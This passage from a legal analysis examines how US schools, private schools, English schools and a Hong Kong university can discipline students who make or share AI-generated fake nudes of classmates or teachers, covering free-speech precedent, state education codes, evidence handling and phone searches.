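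*Anderegg* doesn't directly help a boy who has made a fake nude of a classmate, since his picture shows a real child. He might still use the argument about the privacy of the home. In a footnote to *Mecham*, the Fifth Circuit left open whether a defence like Stanley's could protect someone charged only with privately keeping altered images, because Mecham had not raised it. Some court may have to decide this soon. Tech Policy Press's *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* reports that most of the other federal cases its writer had seen on such material involved altered pictures of real children.

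### Images of adults

A school cannot rely on *Ferber* when the target is an 18-year-old senior or a teacher. It could argue that the image is obscene, but obscene material must depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, appeal to a prurient interest and lack serious value. A plain nude will often not meet those requirements.

State courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state's law covered more than obscenity but survived strict scrutiny. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a similar law in *People v. Austin* (2019), treating it as a privacy measure and applying a less demanding test.

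Those cases were about real photographs. A fake nude does not reveal the woman's body or any secret about her, so a student's lawyer would say that the privacy argument fails. A good reply is that viewers who take the picture for real think they have seen her naked, and she has to live with that whether or not they are right. But judges would have to go a step beyond *Casillas* to accept that reply.

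Defamation law covers part of the gap. Defamation means telling a third person something false about someone that harms their reputation, and the First Amendment allows courts to award damages for it. Passing off a realistic nude as genuine is in effect a false claim that the woman posed for it. A defamation claim fails if the maker shows the image to nobody, and it is weaker if he tells everyone that the image is fake. Some states, but not all, also let people sue for being shown in a false light.

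A school whose student has targeted an adult should therefore assume the image is protected speech and rely on *Tinker*'s two grounds, disruption and the rights of others. *Mahanoy*'s reference to severe harassment of particular people covers adults as well as children, and two of the targets in the Freeland case were teachers.

### Stage 1: the image stays on his phone

The altered-image rulings concern adults whom prosecutors or parents took to court, not students facing suspension. Applying them to the boy in the example means combining them with the school rulings. The result is least certain on Saturday afternoon, when he hasn't shown the picture to anyone.

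Suppose his mother finds the picture and calls the principal. The school can't show disruption, because no other student knows about the picture, and a file on a phone is weak evidence that disruption will follow. The remaining ground is the rights of others. Klaus observes in *Put Mahanoy Where Your Mouth Is* that courts have explored this ground much less than disruption, and she thinks it could become the main justification for school action online. Arguably, he invaded the girl's rights as soon as he made the picture. *Hotaling* and *Boland* give that some support, since the images in *Hotaling* had apparently not been shared and the children in *Boland* didn't know about theirs. But those courts were applying statutes that Congress had written for such images. A school's special authority over speech comes from its need to run a school and protect the people in it, and so far nothing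 has happened at school.

If the girl is a minor, the school has a better argument, that the picture is not protected speech and *Tinker* does not apply. This would probably work in the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits, subject to the open question about private possession. It is weaker in the Eighth Circuit, because the *Anderson* court upheld a conviction for sending a picture and did not need to consider one kept on a phone. In 2008, the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled for a man convicted of possessing altered images. Even where the argument works, the school must find a rule in its own code that covers what a student keeps at home, and few people would expect a school's code to do that.

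A suspension at this stage would be hard to defend, and if the target is an adult it would very likely fail. More evidence could change that. A message in which he says he plans to post the picture on Monday would support a forecast of disruption, and a threat to the girl would be punishable on its own.

The hardest case is when a boy shows the image to no one, but the girl in it finds out anyway, perhaps because his sister tells her. She may then dread sitting next to him, which affects her schooling. But the school would be punishing him for someone else's disclosure, whereas the boy who ran the Albany account chose to show it to his followers.

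### Stage 2: he sends it to two friends

The boy can no longer rely on the privacy of the home once he has sent the picture. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Anderegg* that the right to keep obscene material does not include a right to have others supply it, and the distribution charges in that case survived. The hard question for the school is whether a message seen by two people can be severe harassment of a girl who never received it.

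Some arguments favour the boy. In *Mahanoy* the U.S. Supreme Court counted in B.L.'s favour that she had posted to her private circle of friends, even though the posts risked reaching the school. The early ruling in *C.B. v. Minooka*, the Illinois case, also supports him. And harassment normally means doing something to a person, whereas he has so far acted without the girl's knowledge.

The best answer to him comes from *Anderson*, where the defendant also argued that the law should not reach "private" distribution. The Eighth Circuit replied that a picture sent over the internet can do serious harm to a child however few people first receive it. A sexual fake of a classmate is also much closer in severity to the nooses in the Albany case than to one sneer about someone's English. *Anderson* is an imperfect match because the defendant had sent the picture to the girl herself. Some of the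 makers in Thorn's survey had done the same. A boy who does that has targeted the girl directly, so a school would have a strong case against him even if nobody else saw the picture.

A school could probably defend suspending a boy who sent the picture only to friends if the girl is a minor and has found out. It should argue that he interfered with her rights, since two boys talking quietly about a picture do not disrupt a school. It would need the message and the friends' accounts of what he wrote with it, including whether he urged them to pass it on. It would also need evidence of the effect on her, such as missed days, visits to a counsellor or a request to change classes.

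If she hasn't found out, that last kind of evidence does not exist, and telling her in order to get it would cause the harm the school wants to prevent. Without that evidence, the school would have to argue that the picture is unprotected or that it was about to spread. The second argument is believable but needs a specific fact to support it, such as one of the friends having already offered to put the picture in a group chat.

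### Stage 3: thirty classmates have it

By Sunday night the case resembles the Albany one, with a more harmful picture and a larger audience. The target is an identifiable girl who very likely knows about the picture and has to sit in class the next morning with people who have seen it. Under *Mahanoy*, schools can still regulate this kind of off-campus conduct. If the picture is a sexually explicit fake of a minor, the school can also argue that the image is unprotected speech, and it can still rely on harassment when the target is an adult.

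The proof is also easier to get. A member of the chat can show who posted the picture, when, how many members attend the school and what they wrote under it. Evidence of the effect on the girl still matters most. The school can also forecast disruption, because thirty people who saw the picture are about to arrive, but schools in New York, Connecticut and Vermont should be careful about relying on that forecast after *Leroy*, in which the district's description of the post as offensive counted against it. A suspension letter that describes what the picture did to the girl is safer than one that calls it inappropriate.

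Schools may find it harder to decide whom to punish. The friend who posted the picture is the easiest case. The boy who made it did not post it, but under the Sixth Circuit's rule in *Kutchinski* a student is responsible for harmful speech that he causes or contributes to, and without him there would be no picture. He could reply that he told his friends to keep it to themselves, but that might do more to reduce his punishment than to help his constitutional claim. Whoever passed a screenshot to the second chat also spread the picture. Members who only opened the chat are more like the four students whom the Albany trial judge protected, and a school that suspends all thirty members risks lawsuits from most of them.

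### Stage 4: the picture on the school bus

The limits on punishing off-campus speech don't protect the boy who shows the image on the school bus. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that even B.L.'s side would have treated travel to and from school as on campus. The school can punish him for harassment or disruption, and probably also for showing lewd material while in its care, although the ruling that allows schools to punish lewd speech concerned an assembly. A witness or bus camera footage is enough to prove what he did, and the school can punish him whether or not the person in the picture is a minor.

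The boy who showed the image on the bus on Monday may not be the one who made it at home on Saturday. Under *Chen*, a post's arrival on campus is not enough to justify punishing its author, so the school has to judge the maker on what he did at stages 2 and 3. It can use the scene on the bus as evidence of harm he should have foreseen. Suspending him for "displaying pornography on school transport" would punish him for something he did not do, and a judge could overturn the suspension for that reason alone.

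### The parents' objection

The boy's father may say that what happens in his house is his business and that he has already taken the phone away. He has some legal support, since the U.S. Supreme Court has said that off-campus speech normally falls "within the zone of parental, rather than school-related, responsibility".

On Saturday afternoon this objection should succeed, because the father is best placed to deal with a picture that nobody else has seen, and involving the school would do little except publicize it. The objection weakens as the picture spreads. The Court explained that schools stand in for parents where the actual parents cannot "protect, guide, and discipline" a child. The father can discipline his son, but neither he nor the girl's parents can protect her while she is at school.

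The Court's other two reasons for caution barely apply. A student loses nothing worth protecting if he is barred at all hours from circulating a sexual fake of a classmate, and the picture expresses no opinion, unpopular or otherwise.

Klaus offers another argument for involving schools. Courts in New York and North Carolina struck down criminal laws against cyberbullying, and the North Carolina judges doubted that teenagers needed the criminal law to protect them from "online annoyance". She suggests that if criminal law is too blunt for much of what teenagers do to each other online, schools are the natural place to deal with it. Her argument is weaker for sexual fakes, which legislatures can target much more precisely than annoyance, but it does answer the claim that only parents and the police should get involved.

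### Images labelled as fake

Some makers write "AI" or "fake" across the picture, or tell the group chat it is a joke. Their strongest precedent is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court threw out a damages award to a famous preacher over a mock advertisement about his sex life, because he was a public figure and no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. Students have won with similar arguments. In *J.S. v. Blue Mountain School District* (2011), the Third Circuit sided with a girl who was at home when she made a crude fake profile of her principal, partly because the profile was too absurd for anyone to believe.

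Labelling the image as fake weakens a defamation argument, which depends on people being misled. It weakens a harassment argument much less, since a girl whose classmates are passing round a sexual picture with her face on it suffers whether or not they think it is real. Anderson argued that his picture plainly showed adult bodies, and the Eighth Circuit answered that the harm can be serious regardless of the image's "verisimilitude", or how true to life it looks. *Boland* goes further, because the expert witness had to pay even though he made and showed his pictures to demonstrate that such things could be faked.

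Parody also needs something to make fun of. Falwell was a national figure, and the principal held authority over the girl who mocked him. A classmate who posted a holiday photo has done nothing to comment on, and joking among friends was no defence in *Chen*. The parody argument is most plausible when the target is a head teacher or school board member whom a student has drawn into a public quarrel. A cartoonish image of that person that nobody could mistake for a photograph might well be protected. A realistic nude would be much harder for the student to defend, because he could have made the joke without it.

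## Where a school's power to discipline is written down

A school that wins the free-speech argument must still show which rule the student broke. State legislatures typically list the offences for which a school may suspend or expel a student, and local school boards add their own codes of conduct. Legislators wrote most of these lists before nudify tools existed. Whether a list covers a fake nude made at home can depend on a few words about where an act happened or what counts as a picture.

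### California's rule on place

Section 48900 of California's Education Code contains the state's main list of grounds for school discipline, which includes bullying. Bullying means severe or pervasive conduct, directed toward one or more pupils, that does or can be expected to make a reasonable pupil fear harm, seriously damage their health, or substantially interfere with their schoolwork or their use of what the school offers. The conduct can be an "electronic act", meaning the creation or transmission of a message, image or other communication with a phone, computer or similar device. Such an act can originate "on or off the school site", according to *Cyberbullying*, the California Department of Education's 2026 model policy on off-campus acts.

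Another subsection seems to contradict this. A school may not suspend or expel a pupil for anything on the list unless the act is "related to a school activity or school attendance". The Senate Judiciary Committee (2022) confirmed in a bill analysis that the limit applies to cyberbullying. The subsection gives four examples, none of which resembles making an image at home on a weekend: acts on school grounds, on the way to or from school, during the lunch period, and during a school-sponsored activity or the journey to or from it.

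Some schools and lawyers treat the examples as the whole rule. CalMatters (2024) reported that Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal told a committee that a student had sent his daughter a swastika on Snapchat, and that administrators at her middle school said they had no authority to expel the sender. According to the Victim Rights Law Center's *FAQs* (2025), written for lawyers who represent assaulted students, a California school cannot suspend a student even for sexually assaulting a classmate if the assault happened away from school and its activities. The school can still punish what he does to her at school afterwards, such as bullying.

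*AB 772* (2025), a bill analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Education, reads the law more broadly and suggests that administrators can deal with cyberbullying wherever it takes place. *Does California's Anti-Bullying Legislation AB 256 Encourage Schools to Go Too Far*, by the law firm AALRR, takes a middle position on the 2013 amendment that added the words "on or off". In the firm's view, a school could punish an off-campus message that was related to school activity or attendance and caused, or was likely to cause, substantial disruption.

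The text supports the broader readings. The four examples follow the words "including, but not limited to", and the subsection covers related acts "that occur at any time". The definition of an electronic act specifies where a message may start, and the subsection with the examples specifies what it must be connected with. A fake nude that keeps a girl away from class is related to school attendance in the ordinary sense of the words.

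On this reading, the limit would still exclude some bullying, because bullying can consist of causing fear or damaging someone's health with no connection to school, as in a feud between neighbours who attend the same school. This answers the best objection, which is that bullying by definition already harms a pupil's schooling, so the limit would exclude nothing. The Albany case doesn't settle the point, because the Ninth Circuit ruled on free speech.

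The boy in the example probably did not bully anyone under this law on Saturday afternoon. The 2013 amendment covered the "creation and transmission" of a communication, so making an image was not enough. The current wording is "creation or transmission", which might cover making an image. But he did not direct anything toward the girl, and a picture that nobody else has seen is hard to call a communication.

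By Sunday night the school has a good case for calling the group-chat post bullying. It would have to argue that the post was severe, because the code does not treat an electronic act as pervasive merely because it is online. It would also need evidence linking the post to school, such as the number of classmates in the chat or the days the girl then missed. Monday's scene on the bus fits one of the code's four examples of a link to school.

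Even then, the principal may not be able to suspend a first offender. A California school must first try other means of correction, such as a conference with the student's parents, counselling or a restorative justice programme, unless the offence is one of the first few on the list or his presence endangers others. Bullying is not among those first few. The Victim Rights Law Center's table of offences shows that the same danger requirement applies to a first offence of sexual harassment, a separate ground for suspension from fourth grade up. To suspend the boy that week, the principal would have to explain why he is a danger to the girl or other students.

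Teachers have less protection because, as AALRR pointed out, bullying in section 48900 covers only conduct directed toward pupils. For a fake nude of a teacher, the school could use the ground covering harassment of staff, reproduced in Public.Law's *Education Code section 48900.4*. That ground requires intentional harassment severe or pervasive enough to disrupt classwork, create substantial disorder "and" invade the victim's rights through a hostile environment. A school that read "and" literally would have to prove all three effects, whereas *Tinker* requires only disruption or an invasion of rights.

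### Whether a fake nude is a photograph

The California code also covers "cyber sexual bullying", which means sending "a photograph or other visual recording" to another pupil or to school staff, or urging someone to send one, with at least one of the effects that define bullying. In the text on LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, the picture must be a nude, semi-nude or sexually explicit one of an identifiable minor.

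A boy's lawyer would argue that a synthetic image is not a photograph, because the girl was never naked in front of a camera. State legislators have given this argument some support. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *AB 2212* (2026), an analysis of a bill for colleges, includes a definition of cyber sexual bullying that lists "digitized sexually explicit material" alongside photographs and recordings. The addition would be unnecessary if "photograph" already covered synthetic images. The bill's author told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2212* (2026) hearing that the state developed its Education Code definition of sexual harassment before generative AI tools became widely available.

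The school could answer that the tool began with a real photograph of the girl, that the result looks like a real photograph, and that the definition depends on whether viewers can identify her. A legislature that later spells something out may only be removing doubt. Both readings are reasonable, but the school's fits the rule's purpose better.

In most cases a school doesn't need to decide whether an AI-generated nude is a "photograph", because an electronic act already includes sending an "image" of any kind. The school can charge the student who sent it with ordinary bullying. That is also the safer charge if the person depicted is 18, since cyber sexual bullying requires a minor. The narrower definition of cyber sexual bullying helps mainly against a student who urges others to send the picture but never sends it himself. A 2026 bill on AI-generated intimate images in California's schools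 might have settled the question, but its author cancelled the first hearing that April, according to *AB 2291* (2026) on the bill tracker GovBuddy.

### What California changed in 2025

Lowenthal first tried to change the suspension rule with AB 2351, a 2024 bill that would have let schools suspend students for listed acts outside school hours. For off-campus speech, the school would have had to show that the speech disrupted classwork, caused substantial disorder or created a hostile environment that invaded someone's rights. The bill stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

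His next attempt became law in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 772* (2025) requires every school district, county education office and charter school to adopt a policy by July 1, 2027 on reported cyberbullying outside school hours. Each can use the state's model policy or write its own with local input. The cyberbullying must be severe or pervasive enough to have the "actual and reasonably expected effect" of making school an intimidating or hostile place for the target.

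This threshold is stricter than the definition of bullying, which requires only a reasonable prediction of harm. When the mother's email reaches the principal on Sunday night, anyone could predict that the girl will face a hostile environment at school, but she has not been back yet. The school may have to wait until Monday for an actual effect, although it could argue that her dread of going in already counts as one.

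Schools are "authorized, but not required" to address such acts, and the new section does not make them liable for doing nothing. Assembly staff recommended both provisions after suggesting that members consider whether schools should be responsible for what students do outside their purview. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records that the California School Boards Association still opposed the bill. The association thought the bill extended schools' responsibility beyond their legal authority and would lead the public to expect them to police the internet at night. Supporters replied that existing law was ambiguous about that authority. The protection from liability covers only the new section, so a school can still be liable under Title IX.

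AB 772 gives schools authority to "address" off-campus cyberbullying, which could mean counselling, a meeting with parents or a suspension, but it did not amend the rule that limits suspension to acts related to school. Under the Department of Education's sample policy, students may face discipline "consistent with district policy and applicable law", so principals must still decide whether a Saturday night post is related to school. The new law makes it more plausible that such a post counts, but does not settle the question.

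Districts would do well to edit the sample before adopting it. The legislature told the Department to consider guidance on what makes an act severe or pervasive, but the sample only repeats the threshold. It mentions harmful images but not AI. A district could add that one AI-generated intimate image of a student, sent to other students, can be severe enough by itself to meet the threshold. A district that copies the sample also commits itself to investigating reports in a timely manner, including cases on which the state does not require it to act.

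### Illinois: posting and distribution

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0338* put AI directly into the state's bullying law. It took effect on July 1, 2026, in time for the 2026–27 school year. Cyberbullying now includes posting or distributing an "unauthorized digital replica" electronically if this has one of the effects that define bullying, which are much the same as those in California's law. A replica is unauthorized if the person depicted did not consent.

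The amendment changes less than it appears to, because the law's examples of bullying already included "posting or distributing sexually explicit images". It does give schools an answer to the argument that a fake doesn't count, a point Daniel Krause, principal of Willowbrook High School, makes in *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026). It is unclear whether a still picture counts as a digital replica, because the school law takes its definition of that term from a statute about contracts for the use of people's voices and likenesses. A school's lawyer should check this before the school relies on the new wording.

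The replica clause does not cover a boy who makes a picture and keeps it to himself. The statute mentions only posting and distribution, although Banerji's article describes it as covering the "generation" of deepfakes. The clause also does not cover someone who shows the picture on his phone on the bus, since he sends nothing, but a school could treat that as sexual harassment or public humiliation, which are also among the law's examples of bullying. Bullying must be directed toward a student, so the law does not cover a fake nude of a teacher.

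The main obstacle for schools is an older clause in Illinois law that governs images spread off school premises. Illinois prohibits bullying at school, on school buses, at bus stops, at school events and through school computers. It prohibits bullying from a private device or a place unconnected with school only if the bullying substantially disrupts education or the running of the school and a teacher or administrator has received a report of it. Schools do not have to monitor what students do elsewhere.

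The word "causes" makes this clause narrower than *Tinker*, which lets a school act on a reasonable forecast of disruption. On Sunday night the principal has a report and a copy of the picture, but classes have not met since the boy made it, so none has been disrupted. The clause also has no equivalent of *Tinker*'s protection for the rights of others. If the girl attends her lessons and says nothing, the school may be unable to show the required disruption, however badly she is suffering.

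The school could instead rely on another part of the Illinois School Code, which lets boards suspend students for "gross disobedience or misconduct", including by electronic means. That power is broader but vaguer, and a family could fairly ask why the school used it to avoid a limit that the legislature wrote into the bullying law. Each school's policy must include a process for deciding whether a reported act is within its jurisdiction, so the question of jurisdiction should come up early.

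Krause added artificial intelligence, deepfakes and likeness to his school's cyberbullying policy, a revision he and other district leaders had begun before the amendment passed. He also favours broad phrases such as "violating individual rights". Arwen Lyp, principal of Downers Grove South High School, left her school's wording unchanged because she thought the term cyberbullying already covered such images. Lyp is probably right about the law, but a student who reads Krause's version will know that a fake nude breaks the rules. The specific terms help the school more than the broad ones, which a lawyer could attack as too vague to tell students what is banned. Kristin Woelfel of CDT told Banerji that a policy should also name the person students can report an image to.

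The Illinois State Board of Education had to produce AI guidance by July 1, 2026, but was still working on it when the law took effect, according to *Illinois schools grapple with AI cyberbullying, deepfakes as new law takes effect* (Taxay, 2026). Earlier that year, administrators at Lake Zurich High School responded to sexually explicit AI images of students by going to the police and then running online-safety sessions for students and families.

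### A narrower rule in Ohio

Ohio's bullying statute requires districts to ban the bullying of students on school property, on school buses and at school-sponsored events. Its separate suspension statute, section 3313.661 of the Ohio Revised Code, lets a district's code of conduct cover off-campus misconduct connected to something that happened on district property. The code may also cover misconduct directed at a district official or employee, or at their property, wherever it happens.

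A district that has adopted both provisions can therefore discipline a student for a fake nude of his teacher without showing any connection to events at school. For a fake nude of a classmate, the district needs an incident on its property. The scene on Monday's bus would probably count if the district owns the buses, and a quarrel in the corridor on Friday might also count if the boy made the picture in revenge. If he took the original photo in class, the district could argue that this is enough of a connection. Without facts like these, the image could circulate among thirty classmates all Sunday and still fall outside the suspension statute. California's bullying definition has the opposite gap, since it covers pupils but not staff.

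### Private schools

A private school's power comes mainly from the contract that parents sign when they enrol a child. The contract usually incorporates a handbook, which can forbid whatever the school chooses, within the law. A rule against making sexual images of anyone in the school community, at any time and on any device, would let a private school dismiss the boy for what he did on Saturday afternoon. A public school could write the same rule but would have to defend it against free-speech challenges, as would a non-religious private school in California.

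Many handbooks have no such rule and rely instead on a clause about conduct that damages the school's reputation or community. That clause is easier to apply to images that have spread than to images that nobody has seen. Judges tend to defer to private schools on discipline but expect them to keep their promises. In *Hernandez v. Don Bosco Preparatory High School* (1999), a New Jersey appeals court held that a private school dismissing a student for misconduct must follow its own procedures and treat him fairly, so a school whose handbook promises a hearing has to hold one.

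State law sometimes adds to the contract. Illinois requires nonreligious private schools to adopt a bullying policy that meets the same criteria as a public school's, so the state's new wording on digital replicas applies to them too. Illinois exempts religious schools, whose handbooks may be the only written rule.

A private school with wide power to discipline may not use it. The boy's parents and the girl's may both be paying fees, and the school may fear publicity more than either family. A clear rule in the handbook at least makes it harder for the school to say that it can't act.

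### England

Section 89(5) of the Education and Inspections Act 2006 lets the head of a maintained school in England set behaviour rules for what pupils do when they are off the premises and not in the charge of staff, "to such extent as is reasonable". The Department for Education's behaviour guidance gives examples of conduct schools may punish, including online conduct that threatens another pupil or could affect the orderly running of the school. The department's exclusion guidance also allows heads to suspend or permanently exclude pupils for behaviour outside school.

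English pupils have a right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. But the Convention permits proportionate limits to protect other people's rights and reputations, and a sexual fake of a classmate easily justifies one. In practice, a head has to decide whether a sanction is reasonable. It almost certainly is on Sunday night, when the picture is in a chat of thirty pupils. On Saturday afternoon, before the pupil who made it has shown it to anyone, a head could say that the picture threatens the girl, but a long suspension would be harder to justify.

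The September 2026 guidance on AI-generated sexual images of children adds a safeguarding duty to the school's power to discipline. The member of staff responsible for child protection has to assess the risk to the children involved and decide whether to bring in social services or the police. This duty doesn't depend on disruption or on where the pupil made the picture, so it can apply when a parent reports an image that has stayed on one phone. It doesn't require the school to punish the pupil, who may also need help.

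The new duty concerns images of children, so a head dealing with a fake nude of a teacher has to rely on the behaviour rules. A school can't apply those rules to a pupil it can't identify. Schools Week described a school in the West Midlands where an anonymous TikTok account posted AI-generated memes of staff at pupils' request. Whenever teachers found the account, its owner closed it and opened another under a new name. Those images were not sexual, but a school would have the same difficulty identifying who was behind sexual ones.

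### The University of Hong Kong

A 2025 case at the University of Hong Kong shows how an institution can struggle when the images apparently never left the maker's computer. In July, three anonymous women alleged on Instagram that a male law student had used AI to make pornographic images of some 20 to 30 women, including students and teachers, and that a friend had found more than 700 images on his laptop. International news outlets reported the allegations. Nobody publicly alleged that he had distributed the images.

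The university gave the student a warning letter and told him to apologize. According to the women, it had received legal advice that his conduct was unlikely to be an offence its disciplinary committee could hear, and some of them had to keep attending classes with him. After the public outcry, the university said it would review the case further, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner opened a criminal investigation. In 2021, Hong Kong made it a crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images without consent, including altered ones, but the law does not cover simply making them.

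The women said the problem was a gap in the university's rules. The university knew who had made the images and where he kept them, but was advised that its disciplinary rules probably did not cover him. A rule against making such images would have avoided the problem, whether or not he had shown them to anyone.

California has since moved towards a similar rule for its colleges. AB 2212, which became law in September 2026, defines digitized sexually explicit material and revises the definition of sexual exploitation from August 2027, according to CalMatters' *AB 2212* (2026). The version before the Assembly Committee on Higher Education that April counted creating such material without the depicted person's written consent as sexual exploitation, even if nobody distributed it. A public university that punished a student for creating an image he kept to himself would still face the First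 Amendment question, and it could seldom argue that the image was child sexual abuse material, because most college students are adults.

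## Investigating: evidence, phone searches and fair hearings

Even a school with the power to punish a student has to establish what he did, often without the picture. Sixth Ward Middle School in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, spent a day in August 2025 looking for AI-generated nude images of its students and found none, although students were sharing them. That afternoon one of the girls in the pictures hit a boy who was showing them, and the district later expelled her.

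### A day of questions and no pictures

Around 7 a.m. on August 26, the 13-year-old girl went with two friends to the guidance counselor to support them. She didn't know at first that there were pictures of her too. None of the girls had seen an image, but they had heard about the images from boys. They accused a classmate and two students at other schools of making them and spreading them on Snapchat and possibly TikTok. The fullest account comes from Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) of the Associated Press, who drew on a recording of the girl's disciplinary hearing.

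Administrators and the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school interviewed students, and the deputy searched social media. Nobody admitted anything. More girls came forward during the day. In the afternoon the girl asked to call her father, and she says staff refused. One of the family's lawyers told the school board that staff answered, "We don't need to get parents involved right now", according to Louisiana Radio Network. The district says staff contacted parents that day. Both accounts could be true, since her father spoke to the counselor that morning and came away believing it was "just hearsay and rumors".

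The principal checked again at 2 p.m. and still had no pictures. Fifteen minutes later the girl boarded her bus, where the boy was showing the images to a friend. A photo taken on the bus supports her account, and the superintendent later told the board that video showed at least half a dozen students circulating the images. The girl slapped the boy, hit him again and asked aloud, "Why am I the only one doing this?" Two classmates also hit him, and then she climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him.

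Someone posted a video of the fight on Facebook, and the public demanded punishment for the students who had hit the boy. The sheriff and superintendent said in a joint statement, *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (2025), that officers investigating the fight had obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts and found AI-generated nudes of eight girls at the school and two adults. On September 15 detectives charged a boy with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-generated images, according to *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). They charged a second boy in December.

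### Steps that need no finding of guilt

The sheriff and superintendent defended the decision to send everyone home as usual. Officials had found no image and saw no sign that anyone would turn violent, so they planned to resume investigating the next morning. That was a fair reason not to punish anyone on August 26, but a poor reason to put the girl and the boy on the same bus. By early afternoon several girls had complained and named a boy. Seating him beside the driver, or asking a parent to collect one of the children, would have done him almost no harm if the rumor had been false.

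Schools can take many steps like this without deciding who is telling the truth. They can change seats or timetables, tell two students not to contact each other, put an extra adult in the corridor, and excuse the girl's absences. Under the federal Title IX rules of 2020, which came back into force in 2025, schools must offer these "supportive measures" to a student who reports sexual harassment. The measures must not punish anyone or unreasonably burden either student. Schools often move the girl because she is the one asking for help, but then she loses her class or her friends because she reported. Moving the accused boy first is usually fairer when the change is small.

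Under the same rules, however, the school can use an emergency removal to send him home only if an individual assessment shows an immediate threat to someone's physical health or safety, which a picture alone will seldom establish. Otherwise it has to follow its ordinary suspension procedure.

### Asking the right students

The girls in Lafourche had learned of the images from boys, so those boys were the witnesses. Interviewers learn more by asking bystanders specific questions, such as who showed them the picture, on which app and from which username, than by asking a suspect whether he did it. Interviewing students separately makes it harder for them to agree on a story, and speaking to the suspect before he hears of the inquiry gives him less time to clear his phone.

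The Virginia Beach case *O.W. v. Carr* shows that a student's first denial can be false. In 2019 a 13-year-old boy showed classmates a real nude photo that a 14-year-old girl had sent him months earlier. The assistant principal questioned him and made him write his statement twice. The boy said that another student had borrowed his phone and sent the picture to himself, then admitted that he had sent it. He also said he had deleted it, then admitted to a police officer that he still had it. The assistant principal could press him because other students had already given a consistent account.

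The boy later sued, claiming that the school had forced a confession out of him. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, rejected the claim in April 2026. The law firm Pender & Coward reads the ruling to mean that routine questioning by school staff is not custodial interrogation unless the circumstances are coercive. Police must warn a suspect of his right to silence before a custodial interrogation. Questioning is more likely to count as custodial when a police officer does it. In *J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011), another case about a 13-year-old, the Supreme Court held that a child's age affects whether police questioning at school counts as custody.

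### Evidence that staff should not look at

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess or send CSAM, with no general exemption for teachers. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images, lets nobody but the police see them, and promptly destroys or reports them. A principal who collected one picture of each of the eight girls in the Lafourche case would have had too many images for that defence. In 2008 Virginia prosecutors charged an assistant principal with possessing child pornography after he had a student's picture of a partly undressed girl sent to his own phone during an inquiry. A judge dismissed the case the next year.

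England's Department for Education tells staff who think a phone may contain an indecent image of a child to confiscate it, avoid looking at the image and pass the matter to the person responsible for child protection. They must never copy, print, share or save such an image. In *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying* (Banerji, 2026), Kristin Woelfel of CDT also recommends telling students and teachers not to save or share these images. Apart from the legal risk, the girl in the picture has good reason to want as few adults as possible to see it.

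Staff can still gather plenty of evidence by writing down who saw the picture, when, on whose phone and under which username, with a short description in the witness's own words. Laura Tierney, who advises schools on social media, told Hollingsworth that people should record who is spreading an image but download nothing.

In the invented example, the mother should describe the group chat in her Sunday email rather than attach the picture. If she attaches it, the principal should not print, delete or forward the email, even to the superintendent or the school's lawyer. The safest course is to leave the email where it is, restrict access to the mailbox and ask the police how they want to collect it. The criminal law on possession is usually different when the picture shows an adult, such as a teacher, but each extra copy still adds to the harm.

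### Searching a phone at school

Public-school officials can search a student without a warrant under *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), in which an assistant vice principal opened a girl's purse because a teacher had caught her smoking, and found evidence that she was selling marijuana. The Supreme Court set two conditions for such searches. First, officials need reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will turn up evidence that the student has broken the law or a school rule, which is a lower standard than the probable cause police need. Second, the search must stay reasonably related to its purpose and must not be excessively intrusive, given the student's age and sex and the nature of the offence.

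A phone holds far more than a purse, and in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Students have since argued that schools need one too. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *O.W.* because *Riley* left room for other exceptions. The assistant principal had a report and the boy's own admission, and he looked only in the photo gallery. He found nothing because the picture was among the boy's messages, which shows that a search narrow enough to be lawful can easily miss the image.

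Other judges have applied *T.L.O.* to phones. University of Louisiana at Lafayette (2018) teaching materials describe *Jackson v. McCurry*, in which a trial court allowed administrators to search a phone because they suspected a student had used it to harass another. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, a California appeals court upheld a vice principal's search in *In re Rafael C.* But since 2016 a California statute has generally required government bodies to get a warrant or consent before searching a device, and school lawyers commonly read it as covering public schools.

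The suspicion that justifies a phone search has to concern what is on the phone. A teacher in Owensboro, Kentucky, saw a student texting in class, and an assistant principal read his messages. The Sixth Circuit held in 2013 that breaking a phone rule does not entitle a school to search everything stored on the phone (Denning, *May Teachers Search Students’ Cell Phones?*). The following year, a federal judge in Virginia upheld a search of a student's pockets and backpack for drugs but not the search of his phone (Walsh, 2014, *Law & Courts News in Brief*). Suspicion about a fake nude meets this requirement more easily than suspicion about drugs, because the evidence would be on the phone.

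The Supreme Court did not decide in *T.L.O.* what standard applies when school officials search with the police or at their request. The privacy group EPIC argued in *O.W.* that, because of *Riley*, courts should examine such joint searches closely. The Fourth Circuit replied that the assistant principal had acted on his own authority. O.W. has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether school officials may search a phone without a warrant, probable cause or consent (Gaines, 2026, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*).

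The law firm Poyner Spruill advises administrators to lead the search themselves and keep it narrow. That is sound advice under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, but if the images show a minor, an administrator who finds them will be looking at child sexual abuse material. At the Lafourche girl's hearing, her lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the accused boy's phone. The deputy would probably have needed a warrant, but the principal arguably had enough suspicion to take the phone, even though the girls' accounts were second-hand. She could have kept it switched off, called the boy's parents and asked the police to seek a warrant that afternoon. The police got warrants only after the fight.

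### A phone used only at home

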